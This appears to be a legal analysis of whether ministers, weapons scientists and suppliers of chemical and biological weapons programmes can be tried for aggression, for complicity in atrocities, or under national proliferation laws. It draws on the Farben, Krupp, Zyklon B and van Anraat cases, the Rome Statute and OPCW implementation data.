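The defendants could not fully answer the charge of waging war by saying they had not known Hitler's plans, since the war was public after September 1939. On this charge the judges relied on rank. They wrote that the crime covered people in the "political, military, and industrial fields" who were responsible for forming and carrying out the policies that led to war. If it went lower, they saw nothing to keep it from also covering the private soldier, the farmer who grew more food, or the housewife who saved fat for munitions. They found that the defendants were "followers and not leaders" and acquitted them all of the charge.

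The argument about the housewife is weaker than it looks, because a court could have drawn a line by the size of a person's contribution and by what they knew. That line would have separated the man who drew up the explosives plan from a housewife saving dripping. Judge Paul Hebert agreed with the acquittals but was uneasy about them. He thought the evidence showed armament on a gigantic scale with reckless disregard of the consequences, in circumstances that strongly suggested knowledge. But recklessness did not meet the standard set in 1946, and he felt bound by the acquittals of Schacht, Speer and the managers of Krupp.

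Thirteen of the 23 men were convicted of other crimes. Nine had plundered industrial property in occupied countries and five had taken part in the slave-labour programme, with ter Meer guilty of both. Sentences ran from eighteen months to eight years. Otto Ambros, who received one of the two longest, is the closest example in these trials to the chemist in the nerve-gas plant. He was a professor of chemistry who had headed the armaments administration's special committee on chemical warfare and managed Farben's rubber plant at Auschwitz, and he was imprisoned for his company's use of slave labour. The prosecutors had also raised the supply of Zyklon B to the death camps, which is a question of complicity in murder.

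### Krupp, Flick and Roechling

Krupp made guns, tanks and warships, so its managers could not claim to have had only civilian uses in mind. American prosecutors charged twelve of them with aggressive war, conspiracy, plunder and forced labour. After the prosecution finished its case, the defendants moved for acquittal on the aggression charges on 12 March 1948, and the judges granted the motion on 5 April, before the defence case began. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Order of the Tribunal Acquitting the Defendants* (1948) found that the evidence did not make out even a prima facie case, meaning one that the defence would have to answer.

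The opinion that followed in June repeated the 1946 view that starting an aggressive war is "the supreme international crime". The Nuernberg Military Tribunal treated the gravity of the accusation as a reason to weigh the evidence with particular care. In a concurring opinion, Presiding Judge Anderson (1948) described the accused as private citizens engaged in a private enterprise that produced, "among other things, armament for profit". Timing also helped the accused. Other men had held the top posts at the firm until well into the late 1930s, and Gustav Krupp, who ran it until 1943, was not on trial because the earlier court had found him too ill. His son Alfried took over when the wars were already well under way, much as they were when Speer took office.

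The case on the remaining charges was strong. *United States v Krupp* (1948), a report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, reproduces a prosecution analysis that found the firm's roughly 81 plants in Germany used 69,898 foreign civilian workers, 23,076 prisoners of war and 4,978 concentration camp inmates between 1940 and 1945. Most of the civilians and inmates had been brought by force. The report also describes Krupp employees touring factories in the Netherlands to choose machinery to take to Germany, and says two officials of a German economic office reportedly called them "robbers". Eleven of the twelve defendants were convicted, and Alfried Krupp was sentenced to twelve years in prison.

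Friedrich Flick, a steel and coal magnate, was tried first, with five associates. None of them was charged with aggression. Prosecutors accused them of forced labour, plunder, support for the SS and the seizure of Jewish-owned businesses. The judges convicted Flick on every charge except the last and sentenced him to seven years in prison. They held that taking industrial property, however reprehensible, was not a crime against humanity, and the Farben judges later adopted the same view.

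| Trial | Men tried | Aggression charges | Convictions on other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flick (1947) | 6 | None brought | 3 men; Friedrich Flick, 7 years |
| IG Farben (1947–48) | 23 | All acquitted at the end of the trial | 13 men; 18 months to 8 years |
| Krupp (1947–48) | 12 | All acquitted after the prosecution's case | 11 men; Alfried Krupp, 12 years |

One court, in the French zone of occupation, did convict an industrialist of crimes against peace. He was Hermann Roechling, a steelmaker from the Saar, and an appeal court reversed his conviction. The United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003) treats the appeal under headings that include "The principal originators" and "A leading part", which restate the Farben test. UN lawyers wrote the review for the working group that was preparing a definition of aggression for the Court. According to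 the review, the post-war judges had looked for a high-level position, knowledge, intent and participation in an individual.

### What Article 8 bis requires

Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the definition of aggression that states adopted at Kampala, keeps the verbs of the Nuremberg Charter, except that "execution" replaces "waging". It also narrows their scope considerably.

The crime of aggression requires an act of aggression by a state, meaning the use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. The article gives examples from a definition that the General Assembly adopted in 1974, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. The list does not include building weapons or threatening to use them. The Elements of Crimes also require that the act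 of aggression "was committed". If a government prepares an invasion for ten years and then abandons the plan, none of its ministers will have committed the completed crime. A prosecutor can charge early conduct as "preparation", but only once an attack has taken place.

The attack must also be a "manifest" violation of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale. States added this threshold to exclude small border incidents and cases where lawyers genuinely disagree about whether force was lawful, such as some interventions to stop massacres. They recorded an understanding at Kampala that no one of the three features is enough by itself. The accused need not have made the legal assessment, but must have known the facts that made the use of force a manifest violation. In one respect this is a little easier for a prosecutor than the Farben standard, since a minister cannot defend herself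 by saying that her lawyers approved.

Under the article, someone who ordered nerve-gas shells for an invasion could be guilty of preparing that invasion even if the army invaded without using them. Aggression is the only core crime under which making an unfired weapon could itself be the criminal act. But the definition does not depend on the type of weapon, so ordering tanks for the invasion would count in the same way. The article also does not cover a state that secretly makes nerve gas but attacks nobody.

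The last limit is the leadership requirement. The accused must have been "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. Article 25 of the Statute applies this requirement to every form of participation, so a prosecutor cannot charge a subordinate with helping a leader commit aggression, as would be possible with a war crime.

### Whether an industrialist or a chief scientist could be a leader

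The case for including arms makers starts with the word "effectively", which refers to actual power rather than office. The Elements of Crimes add that more than one person may meet the test for the same attack, so people other than the head of government can qualify. The post-war judges never ruled out businessmen as such. The Farben judges said that policy-makers might come from industry, among other fields, and the aggression charges against the Krupp managers failed for lack of evidence. An arms magnate who could in practice decide whether his country went to war would be a leader on any sensible reading.

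The wording about control and direction counts against this. In the trial of the German High Command, also in 1948, American judges had applied a looser test, whether the accused had the power to shape or influence the policy of the state. Many industrialists influence policy, but hardly any control a state's military action. Kevin Jon Heller objected during the drafting that the new wording retreated from Nuremberg and would leave private economic actors out of reach. Because judges must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, it is hard to read the older test back in.

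Heller seems right about the result. Krauch sat on the board of Germany's largest chemical company, held a government appointment and reported to Göring, yet the judges placed him far below the leaders who could be convicted of this crime. Article 8 bis would make a modern Krauch even harder to convict. A chief scientist directs a laboratory or a programme, so a prosecutor would have to argue that running a weapons programme counts as directing a state's military action. That reading is strained, because the article is concerned with the use of force. The likely exceptions are people whose second role makes them leaders, such as a scientist who also sits on the council that decides on war.

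Speer's case is harder to decide. As a minister he had far more authority than Krauch, and a prosecutor today could plausibly argue that he directed part of Germany's military effort. The judges also reasoned that making arms is not the same as waging war, but that might no longer protect him, because the crime now covers the "execution" of an act of aggression rather than the "waging" of a war, and no international court has yet interpreted "execution".

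### The Court and the tribunal for Ukraine

The Court has had jurisdiction over aggression since July 2018 but has tried nobody for it. Schophaus (2026) notes in *A Significant Precedent* that courts have applied aggression less than any other core crime, which leaves basic questions about it without an authoritative answer.

Part of the reason is that the Court cannot try nationals of non-member states for aggression without a Security Council referral, even if they attack a member. Ukraine has been a member since 1 January 2025, and the Court can pursue Russian soldiers and officials for war crimes there. It cannot try Russia's leaders for the invasion itself without a referral, which Russia can veto. In July 2025 the member states held a special session in New York on these limits. Some wanted the same rules for aggression as for the other core crimes, so that an attack on a member's territory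 would be enough to give the Court jurisdiction. The states did not agree on the change and put the question off to another special session in 2029.

Ukraine and its allies have meanwhile set up their own court through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"*, by the journalist Janet Anderson (2026), reports that thirty-six states and the European Union created the tribunal in May 2026, and that many practical matters were still unsettled. Its jurisdiction rests on delegation, meaning that Ukraine lends the tribunal its own power to try the crime. Schophaus regards it as an open question whether international courts in general work this way or instead exercise a power to punish that belongs to the international community.

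The tribunal was not yet working in late 2026. On 25 November Ukraine's parliament voted, with 293 deputies in favour, to join the committee that will set the tribunal's budget and policy. h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026) reported that Ukraine was the tenth state to complete its domestic procedures, and that at least sixteen must ratify before practical work can start. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law within days, according to UNN's *Зеленский подписал закон об участии Украины в руководстве трибунала по преступлению агрессии* (2026).

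*Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026), from the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine, explains that Vladimir Putin's immunity as president prevents this tribunal from trying him for now, though investigators may build a case against him. The tribunal's statute adopts the leadership requirement from Article 8 bis, so it makes trying the head of a missile factory no easier.

Ukraine's own courts have gone further than any international court. They convicted several Russian and Ukrainian nationals of aggression between 2014 and 2022. *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* (Zubova, 2026) describes how they have since refined the definition and scope of the offence to bring it into line with international law. This is some evidence that a national court can bring the charge when the Court cannot. It does not show that a manufacturer would be convicted, because the international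 definition those courts are trying to match includes the leadership requirement.

### The three suspects after an invasion

Nobody in the programme has committed aggression while the shells are in storage and the army remains in its own country. The same is true if the government uses the gas against rebels at home, because the victim of aggression must be another state.

If the army invades a neighbour, the minister faces a real risk of prosecution for aggression. A defence minister who approves budgets and directs the armed forces should easily meet the leadership requirement. The prosecutor could then treat her order for the shells as preparation, even if the army never used them, but would have to show that she ordered them with such an attack in mind. She could argue, as Schacht did, that she wanted a country its neighbours would respect and that somebody else decided to invade. That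 defence would be much less convincing if she had attended the meetings where the government chose the target and the date. If her country is not a party to the Rome Statute, the Court would also need a referral.

The chemist who runs the programme knows what the shells are for, whereas the judges did not find that Krauch knew of the war plans. But the chemist's knowledge would not be enough to convict him of aggression, because he does not direct the state, and the prosecution would fail on that point before the court considered what he knew. If he staffed the plant with prisoners, he could go to prison for that, as Ambros did.

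An arms trader is even harder to convict of preparing a war of aggression, because he has no position in the state that attacked. The Farben judges also quoted an American ruling that a seller does not join a conspiracy merely by supplying goods he knows the buyer will use illegally. A prosecutor would instead have to charge the trader with knowingly helping with a crime committed in the war.

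## Trying suppliers as accomplices in atrocities

The trader who sold reactors to the nerve-gas plant escaped the earlier charges because he neither fired a shell nor led a state. Complicity, which is criminal liability for helping another person commit a crime, requires neither. Courts have convicted businessmen for selling chemicals to people who killed with them, and in 1946 a British court sentenced two such men to death.

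### A crime, a contribution and a state of mind

To convict a supplier as an accomplice, the prosecutor must first prove that someone else committed a crime. The perpetrators need not be on trial, or even alive. Under the Rome Statute, an attempted crime is enough.

The supplier must also have made a real contribution to that crime. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) summarises the general rules and then applies them to software developers. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone asked whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime. The helper did not need an agreement with the killer and could have acted far away and long before the crime. The International Criminal Court's case law is less clear on how large the contribution must be, but Coco finds good reasons for the Court to adopt the same threshold.

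Most cases depend on what the supplier knew or wanted (the mental element). Few suppliers want a massacre. They sell for money and have usually deliberately avoided asking many questions.

### Two trials over Zyklon B

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that distributed Zyklon B, a fumigant made almost entirely of prussic acid, and sent out technicians to kill lice and other vermin with it. The firm was the exclusive agent for the gas east of the Elbe, and its customers included the SS. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, they were charged with supplying, in full knowledge of its purpose, the gas that killed Allied nationals held in the camps.

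The prosecutor argued that a person who knowingly supplies a state agency with the means of mass murder is a war criminal for that reason alone, and he did not allege that the three men wanted anyone dead.

The prosecutor's evidence that Tesch knew the gas was being used to kill people came mainly from people who had worked in the firm's office. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in the autumn of 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a business trip. According to Sehm, the report said that army leaders had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and that they proposed using prussic acid instead. Tesch had suggested releasing the gas in a closed space, as his men did to kill vermin, and had undertaken to train the SS. Sehm said he made a note of this but burnt it the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered a travel report stating that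 Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin. Another said that Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that it was being used on human beings, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was. The prosecutor said that deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer argued that the SS needed large quantities of the gas to control disease in the east, that another dealer might have supplied the gas used for killing, and that a man as careful as Tesch would hardly have left such a secret in files open to the whole office. He also argued, as a point of law, that selling a material with legitimate uses cannot be a war crime, and suppliers have relied on that argument ever since.

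The court rejected that argument. It convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, sentenced both to death, and acquitted Drosihn. British military courts did not give written reasons, so we can only infer the reason for the acquittal from the evidence. Weinbacher had full authority to act for the firm while Tesch was away, which could be 200 days a year. Drosihn was a technician, and his lawyer had argued that he had no say in the supply of gas. It looks as though a supplier had to have some control over the sales as well as know how the gas was used.

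American judges considered the same product two years later in the IG Farben trial, where they also acquitted the company's managers of aggression. Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, through which several German firms sold Zyklon B. The prosecution proved that Degesch had supplied the gas to the camps in large quantities for killing. Three defendants sat on Degesch's eleven-member supervisory board: Mann, who chaired it, Hoerlein and Wurster.

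The Nuernberg Military Tribunal nevertheless acquitted them on this charge. Another shareholder, Degussa, had long dominated Degesch and housed its offices, and a manager, Gerhard Peters, was directly responsible for running the company. Degesch's board met infrequently, and the judges found no proof that its members had "any persuasive influence" on how the company was managed or any significant knowledge of what its customers did with the gas.

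The two results are consistent, since both courts asked what each man knew and could control. But Tesch ran a small firm, where he dictated his own reports and the bookkeeper read them. In a large group of companies, such reports may never reach the board, and a director is safer from conviction if he asks for less information.

### Frans van Anraat and Iraq's mustard gas

The closest real counterpart to the invented trader is Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman. Between 1984 and 1988 he bought the chemical thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it, through companies in several countries, to Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. Thiodiglycol has civilian uses, such as in textiles, but one process for making mustard gas also uses it in the last stage. Mustard gas burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Iraq used it on Iranian soldiers and civilians during its war with Iran, and on Iraqi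 Kurds. A chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands of people.

Van Anraat's contribution was easy to prove. According to the Dutch appeal judges' findings, reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he delivered at least 1,116 tons of thiodiglycol in twenty shipments from 1985 to early 1988, and supplied at least 38 per cent of what Iraq obtained between 1980 and 1988. The judges also found that other suppliers had stopped during 1984, so Iraq depended on him completely from 1985. Dutch law did not require his help to be indispensable. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, it is enough that an accomplice's help promoted the offence or made it easier.

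Years later, when survivors sued him for damages, he again questioned whose chemical was in the bombs. The appeal court, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2015), thought it very unlikely that the gas had come from older stock, because a government with thiodiglycol to spare would not have kept buying it in such quantities.

Several facts together showed what Van Anraat knew. According to Maya Brehm's *War crimes* (Disarmament Insight, 2009), the judges thought nobody could have used such quantities for civilian purposes. Van Anraat had also concealed where the chemical was going, and an expert witness had found no factory in Iraq equipped to make printing ink or textile dye. Van Anraat replied that he already sold yarn to Iraq, that he dealt with the oil ministry rather than the war ministry, and that he was no chemist. The civil judges accepted that he knew during 1984, and in any case by 1986, that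 Iraq would turn his deliveries into mustard gas. The attacks for which he was convicted took place later, in 1987 and 1988.

The prosecution also had to prove he knew that Iraq would use the gas and not merely store it. Iraq had been fighting for years and was already using gas, so the criminal judges found him "very aware" that Iraq would use it in the ordinary course of events.

The sales broke few rules. Brehm notes that Dutch law required no special licence to export thiodiglycol until the beginning of 1985, and that before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 there was only the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned use. Van Anraat went to prison because of what Iraq did with the chemical.

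Prosecutors also tried to convict Van Anraat of complicity in genocide, but failed at trial and on appeal. According to the International Crimes Database, the trial court held that it had not been proved that he knew at the time that the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population. The appeal judges acquitted him on significantly different grounds, according to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* (Van der Wilt, 2008). They noted that international tribunals had required an accomplice to know of the killers' genocidal intent, while Dutch law asks only whether he knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the result. They did not choose between the two tests because the evidence did not meet even the lower one. *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (Opinio Juris, 2007) treated the ruling as a judgment on the Iraqi campaign itself. Either way, a supplier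 may know that his customer is gassing people without knowing whether the customer intends to destroy a group, as genocide requires.

The District Court in The Hague sentenced him to fifteen years in December 2005. The appeal court raised this to seventeen years in May 2007, although the prosecution had asked for fifteen. The legal maximum was twenty years because he had committed the offence more than once. In June 2009 the Supreme Court reduced the sentence to sixteen years and six months because the proceedings had lasted so long.

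Two of the arguments that failed in the Supreme Court matter for other suppliers. Van Anraat argued that the Netherlands had no right to judge a war in which it had taken no part, but the judges found that the law gave Dutch courts universal jurisdiction over these war crimes, meaning power to try them wherever they happened. He also argued that Saddam Hussein was immune from Dutch courts as a head of state, so his accomplice should be too. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint a year later.

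### Knowledge or purpose

Van Anraat was tried under the Dutch Criminal Code, but the International Criminal Court would have had to apply Article 25 of the Rome Statute, which has two rules that could cover a supplier. One sets a stricter test than those applied to Tesch and van Anraat.

The post-war courts and most later tribunals required an accomplice to know of the main crime. In the *Tadić* case the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "awareness" of its essential elements was enough. The Special Court for Sierra Leone took the same view in 2013, upholding the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had sent arms to rebels notorious for mutilating civilians and is serving fifty years. The Yugoslavia tribunal briefly required more. In February 2013 it acquitted Momčilo Perišić, who as chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff had overseen supplies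 to the Bosnian Serb forces, because the help had not been "specifically directed" at their crimes. A different panel of its appeal judges rejected that requirement less than a year later.

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Coco reads this as requiring intent to assist the crime, but thinks the requirement may apply only before the International Criminal Court, while knowledge remains enough under customary law.

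| Rule | What the supplier must have known or wanted |
|---|---|
| Charge against Tesch, 1946 | Knew that the buyer would use the gas to kill Allied nationals |
| Tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone | Knew that the supplies were assisting a crime, and knew its essential elements |
| Dutch Criminal Code | Knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the crime |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | Acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime |
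| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d) | Meant to contribute to a group's crime, and either aimed to further the group's criminal activity or purpose or knew that it intended to commit the crime |

The judgment against Van Anraat shows how this difference could matter. In explaining the sentence, the appeal judges found that he had no sympathy for the regime's aims and had acted "exclusively in pursuit of large gains". They condemned him for this, but at the International Criminal Court his lawyer could have cited the same finding in his defence.

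A prosecutor could answer that "purpose" describes the help and not the hoped-for result, because an accomplice, as Coco also accepts, need not share the killer's intention. On this argument, a trader who ships precursors to a gas plant intends to help the plant make gas, since that is what the customer is paying for. But the purpose must be to facilitate "the commission of such a crime", and the crime is the attack, which the trader need not want because he is paid whether or not anybody fires the shells. Since any doubt about the definition of a crime must be resolved in favour of the accused, the defence probably has the stronger argument.

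Article 25(3)(d) lets the prosecutor avoid this problem. It applies when a group acting with a common purpose commits or attempts a crime. The supplier must have meant to contribute, but he need only have known that the group intended to commit the crime, and his motive does not matter. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier who knowingly provides or maintains a system for a client that intends to use it for crime.

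The Court relied partly on this rule in June 2024, when it convicted Al Hassan, a member of the Islamist police in Timbuktu, Mali. The first person it convicted under the rule, in 2014, was Germain Katanga, a militia leader in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo whose fighters took part in a massacre at the village of Bogoro in 2003. The judges found that he had helped the attack, chiefly by arranging the delivery and distribution of weapons, but had not controlled it. They sentenced him to twelve years. One judge dissented, partly because her colleagues had changed the form of liability late in the trial. Katanga is an imperfect precedent for a businessman, since he lived among the attackers and led some of them. Still, van Anraat would have had much more trouble with this rule than with the one that requires purpose. The leaders in Baghdad were a group with a plan to use gas,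 and he knew of the plan and kept delivering.

### Cement, oil and warplanes

Prosecutors and campaigners have since tried the same doctrine on larger companies.

Lafarge, a French cement maker, kept a plant running in northern Syria in 2013 and 2014 by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. French investigating judges charged the company in 2018 with complicity in crimes against humanity. A Paris appeal court dismissed the charge the next year, reasoning that Lafarge had wanted to keep its factory open, essentially the argument from purpose. In September 2021 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision. It held that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation whose sole purpose is criminal can amount to complicity, even if the payer is only pursuing its business. In January 2024 the same court let the charge stand. The trial that opened in Paris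 in November 2025 concerned a different offence, financing terrorism, for which a prosecutor need not connect the money to any particular killing. The complicity charge was still under separate investigation then. In the United States, Lafarge had already pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about 778 million dollars.

In the Swedish case, prosecutors charged two former leaders of the oil company Lundin, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, in November 2021 with complicity in war crimes in what is now South Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They allege that the company asked the Sudanese government to secure its oil area, knowing that the army and allied militias would do so by attacking civilians. Both men deny the charges. The trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023 and was scheduled to last about two and a half years. Because the alleged help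 was a request for protection, the causal link is harder to show than in van Anraat's case, where experts could count the tons of chemicals he supplied.

Neither company sold weapons. The case closest to the trader's is a complaint that several organisations, including the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and the Yemeni group Mwatana, sent to the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in December 2019. It concerned bombs and aircraft that European companies had sold to the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen, and listed 26 air strikes that the organisations considered unlawful. They asked the Prosecutor to investigate company executives and the officials who had licensed the exports. Neither Yemen nor Saudi Arabia has joined the Rome Statute, so the request relied on the nationality of the European executives and officials. The Prosecutor must assess the information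 in such a complaint but does not have to open a case.

The case would be hard to bring. Unlike mustard gas, a guided bomb is lawful, and an air force can use the same bomb on a barracks or a funeral. The prosecutor would have to show that particular strikes were war crimes and that an executive knew more than newspapers reported about the war in general. Under Article 25(3)(d), the prosecutor would also have to show that the coalition's commanders were a group that intended those crimes. An executive could add that a government had licensed every shipment. A licence is not in itself a defence to complicity, but it would support his claim that he believed the sales were proper.

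Ten years before the complaint, Brehm hoped that van Anraat's conviction would also serve as a precedent for ordinary arms, because the Dutch judges relied on serious violations of the laws of war and not only on the use of a banned weapon. This reasoning is right but incomplete. The ban also made the prosecutor's task much easier, because every use of mustard gas in that war was unlawful.

### When nobody fires the weapon

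Complicity requires an underlying crime. If Iraq had never used its mustard gas, Dutch prosecutors could not have charged van Anraat with complicity, even though he would have supplied the same chemical, in the same amounts, with the same knowledge of what Iraq was making.

A later ruling in his case shows how closely a supplier's liability depends on how the material was used. Prosecutors asked the court to confiscate about €1.09 million that he had made on thiodiglycol. Under the older version of the law that applied to him, the judges could take only the profit from the offences he was convicted of, which covered nine attacks. The Hague District Court (2010) therefore used witness statements to count the bombs, and found at least 56, including four at Zewa, sixteen at Halabja and seven at Alut. It calculated that filling them had taken 5.77 tons of thiodiglycol. This was a small part of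 the 1,116 tons he had delivered, so the court ordered him to pay €3,493.

The judges resolved every doubtful figure in his favour, so the real share was certainly higher. Still, about 99.5 per cent of what he sold was not linked to any proven victims, and the court could not confiscate the money he made from those sales.

Timing is another difficulty, because the supplier must have the required knowledge when he supplies. Van Anraat's customer was already using gas in a war. A supplier to a peacetime programme helps to fill an arsenal that the government may never use, and perhaps has no plan to use. If a new president orders a gas attack five years later, the supplier has contributed to it, but he may not be an accomplice, because he could hardly have known of an intention that nobody had yet formed.

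The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention* cites the van Anraat conviction as a sign that complicity may make it easier to prosecute those who supply components. The program still proposed a treaty with an offence that requires no attack.

### The minister, the chemist and the trader again

None of the three is an accomplice to an atrocity while the shells stay in the bunker, but they could become accomplices if the army fires the shells at a village.

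If the minister ordered the attack, the prosecutor does not need to prove complicity. Complicity becomes useful if she did not, for example because the president bypassed her and gave the order himself. She had still built the arsenal, and if she kept it supplied after learning what the president intended, Article 25(3)(d) fits her conduct well.

The chemist's liability depends on when he filled the shells. If he continued after the army had started to use them, he knew how they were being used and his contribution was large. Tribunals applying the knowledge test would probably convict him, and the Court could probably do so under the group rule. If he completed the stock in peacetime and retired, he can say that he thought he was building a deterrent. The prosecutor will then need evidence that he knew the army planned to use the shells, such as minutes of a meeting about targets.

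The prosecutor will try to establish the day the trader stopped believing that his goods were for a pesticide factory. Only deliveries after that day count against him, and if he went on describing the goods as pesticide equipment, that will hurt his case as much as concealment hurt van Anraat's. It is no defence that another firm would have sold the same reactors. His best defence is that he knew about a nerve-gas plant but not about any plan to attack, and it is a good one if the country was at peace when he made his last shipment. Even if that defence fails, a prosecutor in The Hague may prefer to use scarce resources on the people who gave the orders and leave the trader, like van Anraat, to the courts of his own country.

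## Trying proliferators in national courts

A Dutch court could convict Frans van Anraat only because Iraq had used the gas. A national court can convict without an attack if its parliament has made producing or selling the weapon an offence in its own right, as Germany has done. In 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf sentenced a man to ten years in prison on charges that included producing a biological weapon, the castor-bean poison ricin. *National enforcement of proliferation and disarmament law*, another unit of the European Union's online course, reports that his appeal failed and that a woman charged with supporting him received eight years.

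A court in Düsseldorf can therefore try people for proliferation, though the International Criminal Court cannot. Courts in other countries can do so only if their parliaments have made it a crime, and three international texts set out what states must enact.

### What states must enact

| | Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Security Council resolution 1540 |
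|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of law | Any "necessary measures" | Penal law | Laws that prohibit the acts; criminal or civil penalties for export breaches |
| Nationals abroad | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Foreigners on the territory, for acts abroad | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Extradition | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| The state's own officials | No exemption | No exemption | Left out if they act under lawful authority |

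The Biological Weapons Convention leaves states the most freedom. Under Article IV each party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The article does not mention punishment, so a government could argue that licences and laboratory inspections are enough. It also does not mention citizens abroad. The parties' review conferences urged states to cover them in 1991 and 2006, but only as a recommendation. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention* cites an Australian act that covers them.

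Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention prohibits states from doing, back the ban with penal legislation, and extend that legislation to its own nationals wherever they are. But Barry Kellman, a law professor at DePaul University, pointed out in *WMD Proliferation* (2001) that "penal" can also describe an administrative penalty, and that police will not put much effort into pursuing abroad something their own country punishes with a fine.

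Neither convention deals with a foreign suspect who crosses a border. A state must be able to try its own citizens and anyone who breaks the ban on its soil. But if a chemist makes nerve agent in his own country and then visits another state, that state can let him leave without breaching either convention. The conventions also have no rules on extradition, although parties to the chemical one must give each other legal assistance.

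UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties, because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It requires states to pass and enforce laws that prohibit any "non-State actor" from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. A separate paragraph requires export controls.

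This was a real addition for nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its parties to pass criminal laws against private bomb-makers. Kellman called this omission inexplicable.

The duty covers only non-State actors, which a footnote to the resolution defines as persons or bodies "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Someone who builds a weapon on government orders is therefore not covered. A prosecutor could argue that an order to make nerve gas cannot be lawful in a country whose own code forbids it, and this is a fair reading of the wording. But the resolution only sets out which laws states must pass, and a government that gives such orders will interpret the definition in its own favour.

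### How many states have complied

Each year the OPCW counts the states that have laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 166 of the Convention's 193 parties had reported some implementing law by 31 July 2025. Of these, 130 had the full basic set, which includes the prohibitions, the penalties and their extension to nationals abroad, and 36 had part of it. The other 27 parties had reported no law.

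Between 2013 and 2025, the number of states with some law rose by 24, but the number that reported applying their law to citizens abroad rose only from 122 to 132. Nine more reported doing so in part. In roughly a quarter of the member states, therefore, a citizen who makes a chemical weapon in another country may have committed no offence under the law of their own country.

The states supply these figures themselves. If a government does not answer, the OPCW generally leaves its previous entry unchanged. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law replied in 2025. Twenty-five of the 27 have at some point mentioned a draft law, but some governments admit their drafts have stalled for years.

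National lists of controlled chemicals also go out of date. In June 2020 the Convention's most tightly controlled category, Schedule 1, gained new entries, including the Novichok nerve agents. Five years later the OPCW could confirm for only 82 states that the change had taken effect in national law. Outdated lists matter more for licensing offences, which depend on the lists, than for the charge of making a chemical weapon, because the Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose.

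No comparable official count exists for biological weapons, because the Convention has no organisation to make one. Parties have agreed to declare their legislation to one another, which NTI, a Washington group working on weapons of mass destruction, lists among the Convention's confidence-building measures, but nobody audits the declarations. Counts of the parties also differ, with SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, giving 190 rather than 189. *A Model Law* (2005), a note in the International Review of the Red Cross, reported that 41 of the 53 Commonwealth countries belonged to the Convention but fewer than ten had passed specific legislation. Resolution 1540 was then a year old, so these figures are little guide to its effect.

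A Security Council committee monitors that resolution, mostly by advising and persuading. According to UNODA's *1540 in Focus* (2026), the Council heard in March 2026 that the committee had taken part in 26 outreach events since August 2025 and had published its first voluntary guide to export controls. The next full review of states' compliance is due in 2027.

### Kellman's laboratory

In 2001, Kellman used an example to show the practical effect of a missing statute. State A has joined the Biological Weapons Convention but has never passed a law to carry it out. Researchers at a laboratory there are testing ways to disperse plague. The laboratory is also exporting something to a customer in state B, which has not joined the convention. Outsiders do not know what is being exported.

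He concludes that the staff have committed no crime, domestic or international. State A is in breach of the Convention, but that breach gives a prosecutor no basis for charging the people in the laboratory. Other governments can ask state A to stop the work, but they cannot properly allege a criminal offence or, without a separate agreement, demand help from state A's police.

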